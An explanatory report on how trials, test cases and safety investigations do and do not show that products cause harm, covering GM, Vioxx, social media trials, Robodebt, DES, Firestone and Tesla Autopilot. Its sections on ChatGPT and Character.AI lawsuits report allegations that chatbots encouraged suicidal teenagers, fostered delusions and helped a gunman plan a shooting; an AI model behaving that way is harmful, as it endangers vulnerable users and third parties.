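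The false story about a house ruined the credibility of the person on whose testimony the case depended, although it had no bearing on how easily an ignition key turns. Lance Cooper, one of the other plaintiffs' lawyers, asked Furman to remove the lead lawyers for choosing the case. Cooper's side argued that the best bellwether was one that would make the defendant put a higher price on the remaining claims. *Lessons from GM Bellwether Selection* quotes them as saying that lead lawyers should convince a defendant that at trial "it will get creamed". Furman refused, and criticised them for focusing "myopically" on one outcome when the trial had also produced rulings that would apply to later cases.

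The second trial, in March 2016, concerned a crash on an icy bridge in New Orleans. The jury found that the car was unreasonably dangerous and that GM had failed to warn drivers, but that the switch had not caused the crash. GM had thus paid no damages after two trials, while its compensation fund had accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anyone who judged the switch by the trials alone would have thought the litigation baseless.

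### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a randomised trial found that long-term users had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as people on a placebo. In August 2005 the first Vioxx jury, in Texas, awarded $253 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died while taking the drug. State limits on punitive damages would have reduced the award to about $26 million.

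Merck did better in later trials. Of the six that Judge Eldon Fallon held in federal court, Merck won four and lost one, and one ended with a hung jury. In 2007 Merck agreed to settle with roughly 47,000 claimants for $4.85 billion. That was about $100,000 each on average, a small fraction of even the reduced Ernst award. The Ernst verdict had made the litigation famous, but the widow received nothing from it. A Texas appeals court threw it out in 2008, finding too little evidence that a Vioxx-related blood clot had caused the death.

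Merck's later court victories were no better as evidence about the drug. The randomised trial had already shown the danger, but jurors had to decide whether Vioxx had caused one person's heart attack or whether age, smoking or blocked arteries had. That is very hard to determine when a drug doubles a risk that is already common.

### One jury and an industry

Judge Richard Posner's decision in *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995) undid the class action over HIV in blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials, and about 300 individual suits were pending. Posner estimated that the manufacturers might lose 25 of them at about $5 million each, or $125 million in total. He wrote that a class trial would instead let one jury of six decide the industry's fate, with $25 billion at risk if the class had perhaps 5,000 members.

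The fourteenth jury might disagree with nearly all of the juries before it. Posner preferred to have many juries decide separate cases, because together they would provide a larger and more varied sample of opinion.

This is a good argument against a single decisive trial, but Posner's $125 million estimate was uncertain too. The 13 cases were not a random sample, and either side might have kept others away from a jury. Even if the sample had been random, one plaintiff win in 13 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to 36%, so the manufacturers could have lost anywhere from a couple of the 300 cases to more than 100. They eventually settled with about 6,000 people for $100,000 each. The total of around $600 million was almost five times Posner's $125 million and a small fraction of his higher figure.

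Critics also object that Posner gave too little weight to the drawbacks of separate trials. Such trials protect a company from one unlucky verdict, but they are expensive, and many of the people with haemophilia were dying.

### The social media trials

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., in the first bellwether trial over social media addiction. The jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that contributed to her mental illness. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the award was split evenly between compensatory and punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%.

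Jurors voted 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages. California requires nine votes out of 12, so one more dissenter on damages could have blocked the award. Two jurors said afterwards that the panel had based the $6 million on what an average person might earn, K.G.M.'s experiences and the kind of job she could hold. Another jury could easily have used a different method, especially for the half meant to punish companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in equity.

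The finding was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The plaintiff had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts she had seen. Meta blamed a troubled home life, and Google said she averaged about a minute a day on YouTube's short videos. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed.

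No other California plaintiff has yet obtained a verdict. Five plaintiffs came close enough to trial for the press to follow their cases, and each had sued the same four companies:

| Plaintiff | Settled | Dropped without payment | Jury verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Snap, TikTok | None | Meta, Google |
| R.K.C. | Google, TikTok, Snap | Meta | None |
| P. M-Y. | TikTok | Meta, Google, Snap | None |
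| S.J. | All four | None | None |
| K.D.B. | All four | None | None |

The companies settled 14 of the 20 claims and the plaintiffs dropped four, so juries decided two. Huamani and Ortutay report that the court had picked K.G.M.'s case and several others at random. If so, the random draw did little to make the decided cases representative, because the parties could remove cases afterwards.

The second plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., ended his case in July 2026, days before jury selection. Meta said he had averaged less than ten minutes a day on its apps, according to Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026), and had created most of his accounts after hiring a lawyer, according to CTV News. His lawyers told KQ2 that he was satisfied with the litigation's overall result and worried about a trial lasting weeks. These explanations could both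 be true, since a boy who barely used Instagram may have had a much better claim against another company. The settlements are confidential, so we can't tell whether he did.

In August, P. M-Y., a 15-year-old from New Jersey, dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap. The companies said they had paid her nothing, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026). She was the second plaintiff in a month to drop claims against Meta.

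All four companies settled before the next trial, which was to combine the claims of S.J. and K.D.B. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta reached its last settlement on 30 October, and Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, notes that settling also spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Snap's Evan Spiegel were likely to be key witnesses. The settlements are weak evidence about the strength of the two girls' claims, because the companies also had reason to avoid testimony and disclosure.

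Legal observers told Daily Journal in July that the early results showed more about litigation strategy than about how the thousands of remaining cases would turn out. The autumn settlements support that view. The next Los Angeles trial is set for March 2027.

### The first federal cases

The federal court planned to begin with the case of Breathitt County, a school district in Kentucky. The defendants had chosen it, according to the *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026), which comes from a group that campaigns against them. All four companies nevertheless settled before the June trial. Reuters (2026) saw records showing that Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance $8 million each, and Google's parent Alphabet $2.01 million, about $27 million in all.

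About 1,200 other districts have sued. Multiplying $27 million by 1,200, which gives more than $32 billion, would be a poor way to estimate what their claims are worth. Districts range from a few hundred students to hundreds of thousands, and the companies paid part of the $27 million to avoid the first federal trial. Tucson's school district is due to go to trial next, in January 2027.

The first federal trial that did begin was brought by state governments against Meta. It opened on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later, after Instagram's head had testified but before Zuckerberg had. News reports put the value of the deal at anything from $12 billion to more than $18 billion, mostly because they counted different things:

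| Reported figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $12.19 billion | Guaranteed payments over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Up to $17.1 billion | The same agreement if other platforms accept similar safety rules and payments |
| More than $1 billion | A separate settlement with Texas |
| About $18 billion | The maximum under the main agreement plus the Texas settlement |
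| $12.7 billion | Meta's own figure for the guaranteed part of the $18 billion |

The first two figures come from Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds the payments to Texas to reach $18 billion. Fortune (2026) gives Meta's own figures, which are $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion dependent on TikTok and YouTube. Meta's guaranteed total is about half a billion dollars higher than Insurance Journal's, probably because it includes guaranteed payments to Texas.

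The reported number of states varies for similar reasons. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that the case on trial involved 29 states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general in the main settlement, while Meta (2026) counts 52, apparently by including Texas. Florida and New Mexico are not on California's list. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the agreement the day it was announced, but two weeks later Daily Journal still described it as awaiting her approval.

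In New Mexico's separate suit, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge added $567 million in August, for a total of about $942 million (Fortune, 2026). Kitson also reports a $25 billion order against Meta in New Mexico, but that case concerned the misuse of people's data and does not belong in any total for harm to children.

None of these sums measures how many children social media has harmed. The states accused Meta of deceiving the public, designing features that encouraged compulsive use and collecting young children's data. They did not have to prove what had made any particular child ill. The settlement also leaves the individual injury cases unresolved. Its safety rules may matter more than the money, since they include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and an independent auditor who could produce better evidence than the trials have produced.

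### The first ChatGPT suits

The first eight suits in California's coordinated proceeding against OpenAI show the first two distortions. Five concern deaths, and two of the people who died were under 18. In the New York Times's investigation of ChatGPT-related crises, three of nearly 50 people died, or about 6%. The newspaper also sought out serious cases, so deaths are probably a much smaller share of all the harm.

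The same legal team brought seven of the eight suits. One of its two main organisations, the Tech Justice Law Project, had also helped prepare the eighth, the Raine family's suit, before another firm took over. In their petition to the Judicial Council of California, the lawyers acknowledge that the Raine complaint drew heavily on their earlier work against Character.AI. They also attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, including Adam Raine, in the petition's case summaries. Because one group of lawyers wrote all eight summaries, the repeated phrase is weaker evidence of a pattern than it would be if eight independent doctors had used it.

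The overlap extends beyond ChatGPT cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center, the team's other main organisation, also filed K.G.M.'s case. Mark Lanier, who won the Ernst verdict against Merck, led her trial team, and the Lanier Law Firm represents the family in one of the ChatGPT deaths. Injured people have good reason to choose experienced lawyers, but this also makes a similar theory of addictive design likely to appear in case after case, while other faults, such as bad financial advice or errors in a medical summary, attract less attention.

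Settlements have not yet had much chance to distort the record of ChatGPT lawsuits, because no trial date appears to have been set. If OpenAI settles the suits with the most damaging transcripts, the first jury may see a weak case, and a win for the company would provide little evidence about the other suits. If the plaintiffs drop their weak cases first, a large award would be equally hard to interpret. To make sense of the first verdict, readers will need to know which cases were scheduled for trial before it and how they ended. Even then, the verdict will be one jury's decision about one person and probably one or two versions of a model.

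### What extreme cases are good for

Plaintiffs' lawyers can reasonably reply that an extreme case can show that a failure exists, even if it is useless for estimating how common the failure is. In 1974 doctors noticed that several workers at one plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had developed angiosarcoma of the liver. The cancer is so rare that the United States has only a few dozen cases a year, so a handful in one factory was enough, without a random sample, to expose the danger of vinyl chloride, a chemical used there.

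The breast implant cases lacked this advantage because connective tissue diseases are fairly common. Suicide is common too. According to the lawyers' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A count of five deaths, or even 50, therefore cannot by itself show that ChatGPT is dangerous.

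Unlike breast implants, a chatbot leaves a transcript. An authentic log of a model encouraging a teenager to die proves that the model can produce such a response, however the family found a lawyer and whatever a jury decides, though it doesn't prove that the response caused the death. Lawsuits can also uncover internal test results that show whether the company knew of the problem. Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of K.G.M.'s lawyers, called her trial "a vehicle, not an outcome" and stressed the value of making Meta's and Google's documents public.

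An engineer can use a transcript from a lawsuit to try to reproduce the harmful response and, if it recurs, fix it. To decide how urgent the fix is, or whether it worked, the engineer needs to know how often the response occurs in the millions of conversations that did not lead to lawsuits.

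## Test cases brought to change a rule or practice

One case can change how a company or government treats thousands of people if it settles a question that all their cases share. Lawyers choose a test case because its facts isolate one such question, such as whether a government may calculate debts with a particular formula, whereas a bellwether case should resemble the rest of the docket. The claimant in a test case can be very different from the other people affected, as long as the answer is the same for all of them.

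### How lawyers choose a test case

Lawyers usually look for four things, and each makes the case less typical:

| What they look for | Why it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean facts | The judge can go straight to the legal question | People with missing records or who were partly at fault |
| A sympathetic claimant | The court will want to help | People whom a judge or jury might blame |
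| A favourable court | The claimant is more likely to win | Courts that would have ruled the other way |
| No alternative ground of decision | The judge can't avoid the question | People whom the system wronged in several ways at once |

These aims can conflict, as they did in the challenge to segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama. In 1955 police arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger, and nine months later they arrested Rosa Parks for the same reason. Local leaders built a boycott around Parks, a respected adult. But a state court had convicted Parks, and her appeal could have failed on a technicality without any ruling on segregation. The lawyer Fred Gray therefore left her out of the federal lawsuit and sued on behalf of Colvin and other women. They won in the Supreme Court in November 1956, nine months after filing.

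### Borel and asbestos

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, and died before his case reached trial.

Borel's lawyer, Ward Stephenson, had already filed the first asbestos product lawsuit, for Borel's co-worker Claude Tomplait, according to Kazan, McClain, Satterley, Lyons, Greenwood & Oberman's *Asbestos Litigation Service*. Stephenson lost that case before a jury in May 1969 and sued for Borel five months later. He may have sued simply because he had another sick client, but Borel's case became a test case when the manufacturers appealed.

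The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, so his negligence claim failed. His victory therefore depended on strict liability, under which a seller is liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller was careful. The appeals court had to decide whether the lack of adequate warnings made asbestos insulation unreasonably dangerous.

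In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict and ruled that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, test it and warn users of foreseeable dangers. The evidence included a 1965 study that found signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers. A 1945 study of Navy shipyards had found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of its subjects had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear.

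The jury set Borel's damages at $79,436. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims, which had cost businesses and insurers more than $70 billion, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*. Asbestos had made so many people ill that many would have sued anyway, but *Borel* gave their lawyers a legal theory that an appeals court had upheld.

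A trial court in eastern Texas then relied on the Borel decision to bar the defendants in 58 later cases from disputing that asbestos insulation was unreasonably dangerous or that asbestos could cause the two diseases. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this order in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982). Many of the defendants had not taken part in Borel's trial, and the verdict did not show when the duty to warn had begun. Juries had also decided about 70 similar cases by then, and defendants had won roughly half. The judges held that the trial court had been wrong to pick one of those verdicts "as the bellwether".

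The legal rule in *Borel* thus applied to later cases, but the jury's factual findings did not. One defendant, Garlock, made gaskets with the asbestos enclosed in a rubber-like coating, and it was entitled to argue that the gaskets released little dust.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used software to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and the government began piloting it in 2015 and later expanded it, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme.

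Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally showed totals for a year or a period of employment. If those totals did not match what someone had told the department, it asked them to explain. If they did not supply payslips, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated their benefits.

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims the benefit for the other half. The student's yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. The software would count $500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculate an overpayment of $175 each time, for a total debt of $2,275, although the student owes nothing. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people who claim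 benefits have irregular work.

People had to disprove these debts with payslips that could be several years old. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaged income alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It kept using averaged income to claim debts, because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions and they did not bind the department in other cases.

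Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took the question to the Federal Court. In February 2019 it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse from whom the department had demanded about $4,000. The department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

In June Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Deanna Amato, a local government worker. The department had claimed $2,754 from her and had taken her tax refund of about $1,700 towards it. After she sued, the department checked her actual earnings, concluded that she owed $1.48 and returned the money. But Amato also claimed interest, which made it harder to argue that the case was over.

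In September the solicitor-general advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government announced it would stop relying on averaging alone, and the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. On 27 November the government agreed to court orders declaring the demand on Amato invalid, and to pay her $92 in interest. The orders applied only to her, and no judge had heard a full argument. But the government had raised hundreds of thousands of other debts by the same method, so its concession undermined all of them.

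The government had claimed about $1.76 billion under the scheme and collected at least $751 million, according to The New Daily (2025). In November 2020 it settled the class action by agreeing to repay the $751 million plus $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, saw too little evidence to conclude that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

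The Royal Commission that the government set up in 2022 obtained far more evidence, receiving over 958,000 documents and hearing 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It learned that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and that cabinet had then been told no change in the law was needed. The commission's final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's report made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

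This evidence led Gordon Legal to reopen the settlement in 2024. The firm alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay nearly 450,000 people another $475 million, plus costs, according to the Mansfield Courier. That is a little over $1,000 each. The New Daily objected that the public might never learn the full story.

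Amato owed almost nothing, which made her case well suited to showing that the method was unlawful but a poor guide to how many of the other debts were wrong, since some people had probably been overpaid by larger amounts. The case also did not establish who had known that averaging was unlawful.

### Settling the cases that would make bad rules

The department's behaviour fits a pattern described in Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). Galanter distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which fight many similar cases. One-shotters usually care most about the result of their own case, while repeat players also care about the rule, because they expect to face it again. Repeat players can settle the cases likely to produce a rule that hurts them and fight the ones they expect to win. Settlements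 generally set no precedent, so the decided cases come to favour repeat players even if every judge is impartial.

Galanter cites Stewart Macaulay's study of disputes between American carmakers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it might have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would guide later disputes. It could settle cases where the facts favoured the dealer. The US government was also selective, taking only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won about two thirds, so its success rate is weak evidence that careful selection helped.

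Galanter presented these ideas as conjectures. A later review, *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, reports that a large body of research has confirmed the relative success of repeat players. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations also tend to have more money and better lawyers, so their success doesn't show how much they gain by choosing which cases reach judgment. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, which draws on a study of a British ombudsman scheme, suggests that repeat players may have less opportunity to shape rules outside court.

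Robodebt is stronger evidence for this part of the theory. The department could cancel a debt of a few thousand dollars to protect a scheme that had claimed $1.76 billion. The tactic failed because Victoria Legal Aid was also a repeat player, and could bring another client's case when the department cancelled Masterton's debt.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first American lawsuits to blame a chatbot for a death. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

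The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all her claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of them proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about why Setzer died.

Conway ruled that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but first had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how the two were alike in relevant ways. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again later.

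Conway ruled that the app was a product only for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages. Garcia could not use product liability law to challenge the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

The companies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. The free-speech group FIRE supported them in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which warned that early rulings on new technologies sometimes become "defaults" for decades. The family replied that answering the speech question would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Conway refused permission in July 2025, noting that the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

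In January 2026 all the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) found no terms and no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case.

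This only partly fits Galanter's theory. The companies sought an appeal ruling on an abstract question, and settled instead of continuing towards a trial about a child's death. But they settled after an unfavourable order, which other lawyers can still cite even though it doesn't bind other judges. They may also have wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The terms are undisclosed, so it is impossible to tell how much a possible precedent mattered to them.

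No court decided whether the output was protected speech, whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or whether Google shared the blame. The speech question has come up again in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A court might answer the question differently in her case, because advice about an attack is very different from a fictional character's conversation with a teenager.

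### Arguments for and against test cases

A test case can be quick and cheap. Amato's took less than six months and needed one client, whereas legal and funding costs used up most of the Horizon settlement. A clear rule can also help people who never sue. But a ruling in one case applies most widely when the system uses the same rule for everyone. If a lender's software penalises certain postcodes, one rejected applicant's case might be enough to establish that the practice is illegal. A chatbot gives each user different answers, so a ruling about one conversation may have little bearing on the rest.

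A case with bad facts can also produce a bad rule. A judge may stretch the law to help a grieving parent, or narrow it to defeat an unsympathetic claimant, and later courts may apply the resulting rule to people in very different situations.

A loss at trial usually does limited damage, as Tomplait's case shows, but a loss on appeal can bind lower courts for years. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Georgia's law against sodomy, and it did not overrule that decision until 2003.

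Lawyers may also have to choose between the client and the cause. They must tell a client about a good settlement offer, even if accepting it would leave thousands of others without a ruling. Derrick Bell argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that civil rights lawyers put the cause first when they kept pressing for racially balanced schools, although many of the Black parents they represented cared more about the quality of teaching. In Masterton's case, the department could cancel her debt without her consent, so she and her lawyers had no settlement offer to refuse.

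## Proving that the system caused the pattern

Case reports alone cannot show that a product makes people ill, however many there are. Investigators who have found a signal usually make four checks. First, they remove duplicate and mistaken reports and ask whether chance could explain the rest. Second, they compare the rate of harm with a baseline. Third, they look for a mechanism by which the product could cause the harm. Fourth, they withdraw or alter the product and see whether the harm falls. Agencies often have to act before they have finished all four checks.

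### DES and a rare cancer

From 1966 to 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated seven young women, aged 15 to 22, for adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Vaginal cancer usually affects women over 50, and the hospital had not seen this type in patients so young. One patient's mother wondered whether the cause was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen she had taken while pregnant. American doctors had prescribed DES since the 1940s to prevent miscarriage.

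Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested her idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971) with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. They added an eighth patient from another hospital. For each patient they found four women born in the same hospital as her, within five days of her birth, and they asked all the mothers about their pregnancies.

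| | Patients' mothers (8) | Other mothers (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Took DES during the pregnancy | 7 | 0 |
| Had lost an earlier pregnancy | 6 | 5 |
| Bled during the pregnancy | 3 | 1 |
| Smoked | 7 | 21 |

Chance was a very poor explanation. In seven of the eight groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken DES, and each time she was the patient's mother. If the drug were harmless, the chance of that would be one in five for each group and (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, for all seven.

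The mothers' earlier lost pregnancies were harder to rule out as an explanation. Doctors gave DES to women who seemed likely to miscarry, so a problem with the pregnancy might have led to both the prescription and the daughter's cancer. But women had been having difficult pregnancies long before DES existed, and this cancer was new in young women. Within months Peter Greenwald and colleagues found five more patients in New York's cancer registry, and all five mothers had taken synthetic oestrogens. In November 1971, before anyone knew the mechanism, the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Later experiments on mice showed that the drug disrupts the development of the reproductive tract before birth.

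A case-control study can't show how common a harm is, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include. Follow-up studies later found that about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual rate. This relative risk (RR) also helps with specific causation. Among exposed people who have the disease, the share who would not have had it without the product is about

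**(RR − 1)/RR**

For DES this share is 39/40, or about 98%, so a DES daughter with this cancer almost certainly has it because of the drug. For a drug that doubles a risk, as Vioxx roughly did for heart attacks, the share is 50%. American civil plaintiffs have to show that the product more likely than not caused their injury, so many courts look for a relative risk above 2. The formula treats every patient as average and can miss people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner because of the product.

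### Firestone tyres

In 1998 Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, found 21 claims in which the tread had peeled off a Firestone ATX tyre, 14 of them involving Ford Explorers. He emailed NHTSA, the American car safety agency, that July and sent it about 30 more claims the following year, but the agency did not open an investigation. It had 46 reports of its own, spread over nine years and several types of vehicle. The numbers looked small given the millions of these tyres in use, and some of the failed tyres might have had punctures.

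State Farm's 21 claims were more worrying than they looked, because the company insured only about a fifth of American cars. That implied roughly 100 claims nationwide, not counting drivers who never made one. But tyres fail for many ordinary reasons, so the agency needed to know whether Firestone's failed more often than other brands on the same car.

In February 2000 a Houston television station, KHOU, reported on fatal Explorer crashes, and viewers began sending in complaints. NHTSA opened an investigation in May with 90 complaints and four reported deaths. By 9 August it had more than 300 complaints and 46 reported deaths, and Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of them still on the road. The agency eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres. Publicity produced much of the increase in reports, but many of the newly reported crashes were real and had happened before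 the broadcast. Reports prompted by publicity can therefore exaggerate a trend while also reducing an undercount.

Shortly before the recall, Ford analysed Firestone's claims data and found that the failures were concentrated in 15-inch tyres, many of them from a factory in Decatur, Illinois. Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, also told Congress that almost three million Goodyear tyres fitted to Explorers did not have the problem. Firestone replied that Ford had recommended too low a tyre pressure and that the Explorer rolled over too easily. The comparison with Goodyear tyres is good evidence that the Firestone tyres were at fault, but it does not rule out the car as a contributing cause, because a peeled tread is much more dangerous if the driver then loses control.

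NHTSA's engineers explained the full mechanism in October 2001, after the recall. They reported that cracks formed at the edges of the tyre's two steel belts and spread between them until the tread came off. A rubber wedge between the belts should have resisted the cracks, and Firestone had improved it in 1998. The agency found a defect in Wilderness AT tyres made before that change, and Firestone replaced another 3.5 million. Congress had meanwhile required manufacturers to send NHTSA their claims data routinely. This requirement created the reporting system in which accounts of the General Motors ignition switch defect were later filed under headlights and steering.

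### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes in which such software had been on within 30 seconds of impact. Two months later the agency began investigating Autopilot because Teslas had been hitting stationary emergency vehicles.

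The investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. They set aside 489, slightly more than half. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown:

| Result of the review | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | **467** | **13** |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
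| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Blaming Autopilot for all 29 fatal crashes would have more than doubled the number that the investigators kept. But the investigators did not always clear the software when they set a crash aside. Some of the 131 crashes with too little data may have belonged with the 467, and the agency later investigated Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system.

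The standing order made a large difference. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the 467 crashes came from several overlapping sources that together held 702 entries. Only 12 were in drivers' complaints to the agency, while 421 were in standing-order reports or the press, so an investigation that relied on complaints would have had very little to analyse.

The common factor was inattention. In the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, the time was at least five seconds in 59 and at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's own test of attention. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and found that it combined weak checks on the driver with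 unusually broad control of the car. If a driver turned the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, which gave drivers less reason to stay involved. The other systems the agency tested allowed the driver's input and then resumed steering.

The investigation did not establish a baseline for comparison. Tesla received automatic data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA therefore did not know how often cars crashed with Autopilot on, and it did not base its finding on a comparison of crash rates. Drivers without Autopilot also miss hazards they should have seen for five seconds. The evidence supports a finding that the design let drivers stop paying attention and that some crashed as a result, but it does not show that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

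On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million in total, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with larger warnings, stricter checks on drivers' attention and a week's suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had been updated by the end of 2025.

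In April 2024, the agency began examining whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, each of one of the three types the agency had already identified. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers could not detect any change in when the warnings began. The part of the update that was meant to stop drivers from unknowingly turning off the automated steering was optional, and drivers could switch it off again while the car was moving.

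Twenty crashes in four and a half months is about four a month, compared with the roughly 18 a month that investigators had kept in their analysis for the year to August 2023. The comparison seems to favour the update, but the 20 were a preliminary count, some reports arrive late, and not every car had the update from the start. A fair test also needs mileage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on and off, and with and without the update. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

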